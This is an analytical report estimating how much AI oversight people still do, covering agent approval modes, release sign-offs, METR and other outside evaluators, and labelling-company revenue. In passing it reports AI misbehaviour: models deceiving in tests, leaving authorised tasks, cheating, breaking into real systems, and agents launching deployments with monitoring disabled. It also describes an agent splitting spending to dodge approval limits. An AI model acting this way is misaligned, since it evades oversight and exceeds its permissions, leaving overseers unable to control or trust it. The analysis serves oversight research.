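Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used these settings in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. New users therefore kept at least some control over individual actions in about 80% of sessions, and experienced users did so in fewer than 60%.

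Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is a reasonable explanation, but many interruptions had little to do with oversight. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, they corrected or informed the agent in only about 3% of turns.

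Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. The user who picks one makes a real decision, but the agent has chosen when to ask and which options to present.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Agents that do better work need less correction, so the drop in interventions isn't good evidence that staff had stopped paying attention.

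Anthropic studied almost 1 million tool calls (single actions such as running a search or sending an email) made by agents that customers built themselves. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where approving every step is less practical.

The 73% figure is the share of actions with a human "in the loop", which is a much looser description than "approved by a person". Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. The sample also gives a job with 500 actions 500 times the weight of a job with one. But customers may review the results later in ways Anthropic can't see, so the true human share could be higher.

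### When a model approves the actions

Anthropic has since changed the arrangement that the February study describes. On August 14, 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, it announced the same change for most of its other apps. A model now checks each action and blocks only the risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user, and after repeated blocks Claude Code returns to manual approval.

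Anthropic's reason is that people had stopped reading the prompts closely, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that they gave plans more thought. The high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because most requests were probably harmless.

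The effect of auto mode on the human share depends on what the user did before. If a person used to approve 100 actions one by one, the human share was 100%. If that person now approves one plan and a model checks the 100 actions, the human share of actions checked falls to zero, although the person may have thought harder about the plan than about any of the prompts. But by June, 25% of interactive sessions already started with permission prompts switched off. When those users move to auto mode, the human share stays at zero and oversight increases.

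Customers can still review the finished work. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents work overnight and return pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all internal Claude Code work but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The human share by kind of review

The human share of review for a single job can be 0% or 100%, depending on what is counted. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions overnight and produces 200 lines of code, and the company stores the actions as 40 transcripts. A model approves the actions, an automated monitor reads the transcripts and flags none, and an engineer reads all the code in the morning. People have reviewed 0% of the actions and transcripts, but 100% of the code.

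| Kind of review | Human share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that safety staff read, Anthropic, August 2026 | 0.00002–0.0003% | Rough published counts |
| Monitor's flags that safety staff read, Anthropic, August 2026 | 0.02–0.15% | Rough published counts |
| Agents' output that non-technical users read, Anthropic, late 2026 | 10–50% | Guess from reading time |
| Merged code that a person reads, Anthropic, late 2026 | 10–65% | Guess from growth in output |
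| Claude Code sessions with some manual approval, early 2026 | 55–80% | Anthropic's study |
| Claude Code sessions with some manual approval, late 2026 | 5–50% | Guess from the new default |

The last row assumes that most customers keep the default setting. Its upper limit allows for people who had already chosen manual approval, whose settings Anthropic didn't change, and for large organisations that were slower to switch. The range is for sessions rather than actions. Many users had told Claude Code to stop asking about common commands, so people approved a smaller share of individual actions even in sessions that still showed prompts.

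## Estimating the human share of release decisions and outside review

People still make the final decision to release a frontier model at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the human share of these decisions is 100%. The people who sign off have probably seen very little of the underlying evidence. Models produce most of it, and staff condense it before it reaches them.

### Who signs off on a release

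Pistillo and colleagues say that labs have handed decision-making to agents less than any other part of AI research. In their account, the consequential yes-or-no decisions are made by senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers, and safety and security committees.

Each lab sets out its procedure in a safety framework. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision and informed the board. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but Pistillo and colleagues cite the July 2026 version as evidence that people still make these decisions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the current officer as Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders.

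Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the board can delay a release. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a danger threshold cannot go into general release until a corporate governance body finds its safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) adequate.

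These rules establish who has authority, but they don't set a minimum amount of raw evidence that the person signing must look at.

### What the person signing has seen

For Mythos 5.1, staff condensed the test results into a card of more than 200 pages. At two minutes a page, an executive would need about seven hours to read it.

An executive who relies on the card alone reads none of the test transcripts. A conscientious executive might also open 50 of them. The tests produced between 20,000 and 90,000 transcripts, so 50 is between 0.06% and 0.25% of the total.

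| Step in an Anthropic release, late 2026 | Human share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 100% | Company policy |
| Test transcripts that any expert read | 0.2–4.5% | Rough published counts |
| Test transcripts that the person signing read | 0–0.25% | Guess |

The figure in the last row would be low in any large organisation. A hospital director who approves a new treatment doesn't read every patient's chart, but can usually rely on doctors who did. In contrast, people at Anthropic read less than 5% of the test transcripts.

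Executives also can't weigh a problem that nobody has noticed. A commentary on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier. The company then raised its past rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who approved a release during those months did so without knowing about the gap.

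### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

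A refusal is better evidence of human authority than an approval, because a committee that approves every model leaves the same record whether or not it studies the evidence. In this case, the refusal stopped a release that OpenAI had planned.

It is still hard to tell how much human judgement went into the decision. If OpenAI had fixed a pass mark in advance and the model clearly missed it, people contributed mainly by setting the mark and sticking to it. If the results were mixed, people had to weigh them. Models may also have graded most of the tests, as they did in OpenAI's main safety tests in 2025. An estimator should therefore record the decision as "people only" and the grading as "not stated".

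### When Claude reviews the assessment

Anthropic also uses models to review the documents that support its decisions. Mythos 5 did this for the Mythos 5.1 card, and the card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a similar review by Claude, about two pages long, after the company's overall assessment of misalignment risk.

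This kind of review needs three rows in the coder's spreadsheet, because staff write the assessment, a model reviews it, and staff decide which criticisms to accept. Only the second row can be coded "model only", and only if colleagues did not also review the draft.

Suppose two colleagues review a draft, and then Claude joins them as a third reviewer. The human share of reviewers falls from 100% to 67%, although the colleagues do the same work as before. If the lab then decides that Claude's review is enough and drops the colleagues, the share falls to zero. An estimator needs to know whether the share fell because the lab added Claude or because it removed people.

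Claude can read far more background material than a busy colleague. But Anthropic, which makes the model, chooses what material it gets and what to do about its objections, so Claude's review is an internal check.

### Meta's plan to automate risk reviews

Meta has gone further in automating the decision itself, though for product changes rather than frontier model releases. In May 2025, NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks on services such as Instagram and WhatsApp. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and the required fixes. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues.

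In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated processes replaced manual reviews. That suggests the plan went ahead, but it doesn't show whether the company reached 90%.

If Meta did automate 90% of decisions, people would decide 100 of every 1,000 cases. Those 100 could include nearly all the serious ones, so the quality of oversight would depend mostly on how well the questionnaire sorts cases. If 2% of the 900 automated cases were serious, 18 serious cases would be decided without a person. As with an agent monitor's flags, people could find this out only by checking a sample of the cases they never saw.

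### Outside reviewers and their hours

People outside the labs also do some of the review, much of it at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In an early example, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended outside assessment to agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

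The best figures on effort come from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. Anthropic's agents worked up to 5 million hours a week, which over the same period comes to as many as 55 million hours, or 50,000 for each hour of METR's time. No team of that size could read the agents' work, and METR relied on internal data and about 15 staff interviews.

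In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

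OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their assignments. Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including misbehaviour that existing tests may have missed. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

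| Outside review | People | Length | Hours if full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's research-speed study at Anthropic | 2.5 (full-time equivalent) | 11 weeks | 1,100 |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing | 240 a week |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 4,200 |

The last two figures are upper limits, since some team members may work part-time. The two METR rows may include some of the same people, so adding them could count their hours twice.

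Outside review can be useful even before an evaluator reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first ran an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while collecting material to send to METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The share of transcripts reviewed by people hardly changed, but preparing evidence for outsiders led staff to discover a failure in the automated search.

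### Scope, redaction and delay

The two labs offer different terms. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic as saying it cannot veto what METR's embedded team publishes. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

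OpenAI gives each assessor access for a specific assignment. It can ask to delay publication and to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo says OpenAI can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

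Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Gyges (2026) questions Anthropic's arrangement too, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. During the research-speed study, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment for the study, but noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

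Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can publish a damning report, but it can't stop a release. Its staff therefore count toward the human share of review but not of release decisions.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

METR's reviews give some idea of what a few people can add to a long company document. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey in which, METR noticed, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

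METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a similar verdict in October. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. METR's best guess was also "low", but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

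The October review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

METR had much better access for its two November publications but less freedom to show its evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

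The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the eleven-week study. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped the planned check of its computing power before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

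Brinsa gives an example of what the public can miss. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. The public statement was accurate, but readers would have learned more if Anthropic had put the figure at about two.

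Brinsa also reports that McCandlish conceded outsiders can't easily verify METR's findings with so much redacted. He defended the redactions on commercial grounds. Those grounds may well be sound, but outsiders still have to trust a summary from the very small METR team that could examine the main evidence directly.

### How far evaluators rely on models

Outside evaluators also use models, so not all of their work counts as "people only". METR says AI companies give it access and free tokens (an allowance for running their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In the Anthropic study, it used the tokens mostly for data analysis.

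METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) already describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning before the model's release. The review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. Sometimes only a model checks the author's work. In a METR note on what Anthropic's growth in code implies about its researchers' productivity, Kwa (2026) states that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

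Interviews were a small part of the eleven-week study. If two METR staff attended each of the 15 interviews for an hour, the interviews took 30 staff hours, or about 3% of the total. Reading, analysis and writing probably took up most of the rest, and models can help with all three. The closest code for the study as a whole is "person helped by model", with people responsible for the conclusions.

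This help matters most when the evaluator uses the company's own model. A METR researcher may catch a mistake Claude makes in analysing data about Claude, but evaluators could reduce the risk by repeating important calculations with another company's model or by hand. They could also publish how many transcripts they read themselves and how many a model read for them, information they would also want from a lab.

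### Decisions that labs could promise not to delegate

Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs list "non-delegable decisions", which they will always reserve for people. Candidates include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, shutting down agents, and weakening the oversight of agents.

Labs have made few firm promises of this kind. Anthropic is considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, according to its November stock-market filing, but it hasn't said which decisions. Having people sign off today is also weaker than a commitment to keep doing so, since a company can change its own policy.

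Anthropic has already loosened some of its commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the company dropped its unilateral promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. He also points out that a separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both as necessary for flexibility.

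A list of reserved decisions would also need clear boundaries. Suppose a lab requires human approval for any experiment costing more than $10,000, and an agent starts 200 experiments at $9,000 each. The agent has spent $1.8 million without human approval, although people approved every experiment above the limit. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest that labs also report how much computing power agents can allocate without permission.

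One proposal is for labs to test whether the people approving decisions reserved for people form their own judgement. A lab would plant flawed proposals among those that agents submit and count how many of the flawed ones are rejected. If people rejected 12 of 20, the score would be 60%, which is far more informative than a record that a person signed all 20.

Labs would also have to report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. If "weakening the oversight of agents" were on the company's list of reserved decisions, it would arguably have to report those launches.

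## Checking the estimates against the labelling industry

Labs buy much of their human labelling from outside companies, so an estimator can compare what labs say with those companies' revenue. If people still grade many of a model's answers, someone should have been paid for it. The two sets of figures are fairly independent because labelling companies mainly want to show investors that they are growing, while labs want to show the public that they are careful.

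This check is still rough, because a lab may pay the same contractor to grade a model's answers and to write new tasks for it to practise on, and only the grading is oversight. Payments to labelling companies also leave out oversight by the lab's own staff. Anthropic's safety staff, for example, read about 50 agent transcripts each week.

### The companies and their revenue

The most recent figures are for Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting company and now finds doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train and test models. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines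 Lab.

In its profile *Mercor*, the investment research firm Sacra gives a much larger figure, estimating that the company reached $3 billion in annualised revenue at the end of October. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so this means about $250 million in October. If Mercor grew steadily from June to October and then stays at that level, its 2026 revenue will be closer to $2 billion. Using $3 billion would therefore overstate the year's work by about half.

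The figures for Mercor's rivals are older. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had earned more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million. Turing, which started by supplying software engineers, reported about $300 million for the same year. Handshake, a careers network for students and graduates, entered the business in 2025. Adding these numbers to Mercor's for 2026 would not give a useful industry total, because customers move between suppliers. For example, Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and could have sent the same work to another company.

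Headcounts are even less reliable than revenue. Mercor's chief executive says the company's network has more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Sacra counts a little over 30,000 contractors active each week, or about 0.6% of that network. Scale's roughly 300,000 contractors are also people available to work, and many may do no work in a given month.

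### What followed the 2025 cuts

While specialist work grew, several companies cut other staff and contractors. In July 2025, Scale laid off about 200 employees and stopped working with about 500 contractors. In September, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled data for its chatbot. Wired reported the same month that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had dismissed more than 200 people who rated and improved Google's AI products.

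Only the GlobalLogic case comes with direct evidence of automation. Wired saw internal documents suggesting that the raters' work was helping to train a system that could rate answers automatically. Scale made its cuts weeks after Meta bought 49% of the company, a purchase that led OpenAI and Google to take business elsewhere. xAI said it was scaling back its generalists and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

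About 1,200 people lost work in these cuts, not counting Scale's own employees. That is far fewer than Mercor's 30,000 active contractors, but many of those contractors work only a few hours a week. If all 1,200 had worked full-time, they would have worked about 1.2 million hours in six months. By the estimate below, that equals 14% to 32% of the hours Mercor's contractors worked in the first half of 2026.

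Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June, so demand for specialists kept growing. Radha Basu, who leads the labelling company iMerit, sees a similar change in India. Ananthu C U (2026) reports in *iMerit's Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India's data annotation jobs* that workers there can move into model evaluation, red-teaming and oversight. Basu has a reason to be optimistic because her company sells this kind of work, and the existence of these jobs doesn't show how many of the dismissed generalists got one.

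Cheap general work didn't disappear either. In November 2025, the press reported that Mercor had ended a project for Meta with about 5,000 contractors and offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21.

### Turning revenue into hours

The basic calculation is:

hours worked = revenue × share paid to workers / average pay per hour

According to Sacra, Mercor pays contractors 60% to 70% of its revenue. Qiezi (2026), retelling The Information's report for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, puts the share at about two-thirds and Mercor's second-quarter gross margin at 33%. These last two figures are consistent, since paying out two-thirds of revenue leaves a third.

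Hourly pay is harder to estimate. Sacra cites earlier disclosures of average earnings above $85 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports that one contractor earned about as much in a week as a radiologist earned in an hour.

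When hourly rates vary this much, using a simple average of them can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a company pays $50 million to generalists at $20 an hour and $50 million to specialists at $150. The simple average of the two rates is $85, which implies 1.2 million hours. But the generalists worked 2.5 million hours and the specialists about 330,000, for a total of 2.8 million. The correct average is total pay divided by total hours, or about $35.

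It isn't clear how Mercor calculated its $85, so the example below uses $100 for the low case, in which specialists do most of the work, and $50 for the high case, in which generalists do much of it.

| Mercor, first half of 2026 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | $614 million | $614 million |
| Share paid to contractors | 60% | 70% |
| Average pay per hour | $100 | $50 |
| Hours worked | 3.7 million | 8.6 million |
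| Hours for makers of foundation models (91%) | 3.4 million | 7.8 million |

The last row assumes that labs pay the same rates as other customers.

The number of active contractors provides a check. If 30,000 people worked in each of the 26 weeks, they averaged between 5 and 11 hours a week, which is plausible for specialists with other jobs. If they had averaged 20 hours, the same payments would come to only $24 to $28 an hour, and Sacra's figure for average pay would have to be far too high.

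The inputs also need updating every year. According to Qiezi, Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors in 2030. An estimate for that year that still assumed contractors received two-thirds of revenue would overstate their hours by about half.

Mercor also expects the labs that make foundation models to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and to large companies in other industries. If its total revenue doubled while the labs' share fell from 91% to a third, the labs would be paying it 27% less. In that case, its revenue growth would not show that oversight of frontier models had grown.

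### How much of the work is oversight

Palazzolo writes in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* that Mercor's contractors help to improve a model "by rating the AI's answers or teaching the model a better approach". Rating is oversight because the contractor judges what the model did. Teaching is mostly production rather than oversight, since an accountant who writes a tax return for a model to imitate, for example, may never see the model's own attempt.

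Many projects include both oversight and other work. Suppose specialists spend 100 hours on a set of tax exercises: 45 preparing the client files and questions, 20 writing reference answers, 20 writing rubrics and 15 grading a model's attempts. If only grading counts as oversight, its share is 15%. Rubrics set the rules that a model grader will apply, so it is worth also recording the share with rubric writing included, which is 35%.

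The share would be much higher for a project made up almost entirely of comparing answers, and could be near zero for one that builds software for agents to practise on. For Mercor's work as a whole, 10% to 50% is a reasonable guess. Applying that range to the hours for makers of foundation models gives between 340,000 and 3.9 million hours of oversight in six months.

The earlier estimate for training assumed that people compared two answers between 1.4 million and 13.3 million times for one model. At three minutes per comparison, that would take 71,000 to 665,000 hours. If the five labs that The Information named had split Mercor's oversight hours equally, each would have received between 68,000 and 780,000 hours. The labs certainly didn't buy equal amounts, and they also use other suppliers. Still, the labelling industry appears large enough for any figure in the earlier range, so the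 spending data are consistent with the estimate but don't narrow it.

At five minutes each, Anthropic's 133 million contractor chats would have taken 11 million hours, more than Mercor's contractors worked for all its customers in six months, even in the high case. So the chats probably averaged less than five minutes, took place over a long period, or mostly went through other companies. At one minute each, they would have taken 2.2 million hours, which is easier to believe but leaves little time for careful judgement in a typical chat.

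The check is too coarse to test the earlier red-teaming guess of 1,000 to 5,000 human hours of attacks on one model. Even 5,000 hours is only about 0.15% of the hours labs buy from Mercor in the low case, so a tenfold error in the guess would not be noticeable in Mercor's revenue.

### From ratings to rubrics and simulated offices

The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's model in 2022 earned at least $15 to $19 an hour if they finished two sets of conversations an hour. At $85 an hour, the same money buys about a fifth as many hours. Labs pay the higher rate partly because they are buying a different kind of work.

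Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), for example, tests agents on professional tax work in 50 simulated environments containing 1,789 files, or about 36 each. In one case, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly found that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a lot if the sale fell through.

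A generalist comparing two answers to Anna's question might well prefer the one that left out the deadline, because it is shorter and still correct. A tax specialist knows the answer should include the deadline. Once the specialist adds it to a rubric, a model grader can check for it in every later attempt by any number of agents. HealthBench uses its physicians' criteria in the same way.

Agents can also practise in simulated workplaces. Mercor acquired Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Building these simulations takes a lot of skilled human work, but ordinary code can often check what the agent does in them, such as whether it sent the right invoice to the right customer. Qiezi reports that some researchers expect these environments to replace human feedback in some settings.

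This is how spending on people can rise while their share of the judgements falls. Suppose an invented lab pays generalists to judge answers in the first year. In the second year, it pays specialists to spend 90% of their time writing rubrics, at two hours each, and 10% checking a model grader's work. The grader applies each rubric to 1,000 answers. Leaving out the labelling company's fee, the figures would be:

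| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on people | $10 million | $40 million |
| Pay per hour | $20 | $100 |
| Human hours | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Answers that people judge | 10 million | 400,000 |
| Answers that models judge | 10 million | 180 million |
| Human share of judgements | 50% | 0.2% |

In the second year, the lab spends four times as much on people, who work 20% fewer hours and make 96% fewer judgements. Whether its oversight has become worse depends on how good the rubrics are. If they are good, the second-year grades may be better than the generalists' quick choices. But if 5% of the 180,000 rubrics contain a serious mistake, 9 million answers could be graded wrongly, and people checking 400,000 answers would see only about 20,000 of them.

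Record revenue at a labelling company is therefore weak evidence that people are judging more of what models do, and better evidence that labs still need human expertise to define what a good answer is.

### What the labs can afford

Labs' budgets provide a check from the buyer's side. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data that year, and less later. The total may include licences for books and news articles, so it is an upper limit on what OpenAI planned to spend on labelling under that heading.

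If the whole $500 million went through companies with Mercor's costs, it would buy between 3 million and 7 million hours of work. The earlier guess was that models score between 100 million and 1 billion answers in a training run. People would need 2.5 million hours to judge 100 million answers in pairs, at three minutes a pair, which OpenAI could just about afford. A billion answers would take 25 million hours, at least three and a half times what the budget could buy.

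If the low end of the guess is right, a lab that uses models for scoring does so by choice, perhaps because they are faster or more consistent, but at the high end it has no realistic alternative. Judging an agent that has worked for several hours also takes far longer than three minutes, so human grading of long tasks would become unaffordable much sooner.

Anthropic's costs give only a looser limit. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on the computing power that serves customers. The remaining $2.9 billion had to cover salaries, offices and everything else, including labelling.

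More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its public share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure leaves about $8 billion. Most of that probably went on staff, including pay in shares, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of labelling costs.

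The comparison with spending on computing is more useful. Mercor received about $559 million from all the makers of foundation models in the first half of 2026, or 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic could have paid for several times as much human labelling without greatly changing its total costs. Finding enough people with the right skills and waiting for their answers would have been more of a problem than the expense.

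### When labellers use models

All these calculations assume that people paid to judge answers do the judging themselves. Some labellers ask a chatbot instead, so the real human share is lower than the recorded one.

The best-known measurement comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for which Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They used a trained classifier to detect model-written text and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted in their answers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and it probably overstates how many people cheated on other kinds of work at the time, because chatbots are very good at summarising.

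In a follow-up on another platform, the same group and several colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. A 2025 survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero suggests the habit has lasted, as 34% of participants in online research admitted to using a language model to help with open-ended questions. The true figure could be higher, since some people may not want to admit it.

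None of these participants were specialists vetted by a labelling company for a frontier lab. A lawyer earning $400 an hour has more to lose by cheating, and companies can monitor their contractors' screens. But chatbots in late 2026 can give a convincing legal opinion, which those of 2023 often couldn't. Cheating is also harder to detect in ratings than in essays, because a choice between two answers contains no telltale phrasing.

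Labelling companies don't always know who is working for them. Sacra cites a Forbes report of suspected North Korean contractors in Mercor's network and of fraud involving bonus payments. If a company struggles to confirm who its contractors are, it will also struggle to confirm that they worked without help.

Mercor is open about some of its use of models. Its software interviews applicants for 20 minutes and assesses their answers, so a model helps to choose the human judges. Foody also says the company spends three times as much on inference (running models) as on its employees' salaries. He presents this as help for Mercor's own team, so it is not evidence that models do the contractors' grading, but some of the money that labs pay for human expertise clearly goes to running models.

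A simple correction is to multiply the recorded human share by the proportion of labellers who work unaided. If people officially give 10% of the grades in a test, but 30% of those people copy a model's verdict, the real human share is 7%. In the Mercor example, if models do between 10% and 40% of the oversight work, the range falls from 340,000–3.9 million hours to roughly 200,000–3.5 million. This correction matters less than the uncertainty about pay and what counts as oversight.

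Copying does more damage when a lab uses human grades to check a model grader. Suppose the grader matches 75% of the grades from people who work unaided, and 95% of the grades from people who secretly copy a similar model. If 30% of the checkers copy, the lab will measure 81% agreement and conclude that its grader is better than it is.

Labs can test for this by including tasks on which popular chatbots are known to make a particular mistake. Specialists working unaided will sometimes get these wrong too, but if many make the same mistake as the chatbots, some of them are probably copying.

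## Combining the estimates into a trend

The human share of most kinds of oversight probably fell between 2023 and late 2026. It fell much more for some kinds of work than for others, and for release decisions it did not fall at all.

### Putting the estimates in one table

Each kind of work needs its own row, with the same unit in every column. The earlier estimates for attacks cover 2022, 2024 and late 2026, so the cells for 2023 and 2025 each span the full range of the estimates before and after them. People wrote 90–100% of attacks in 2022 and 20–80% in 2024, which gives 20–100% for 2023. The grading estimates for 2023 also cover 2024.

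The last column shows how strong the evidence is for late 2026. "Good" means company policy or a direct study supports the figure, "fair" means it comes from rough published counts, and "poor" means it is mostly a guess.

| What people do | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write attacks for tests | 20–100% | 2–80% | 2–72% | Poor |
| Judge answers in training | 5–50% | 1–30% | 0.3–21% | Poor |
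| Give first-round grades in tests | 10–90% | 1–30% | 0.1–10% | Fair |
| Write scenarios and criteria for tests | 80–100% | 60–100% | 50–95% | Fair |
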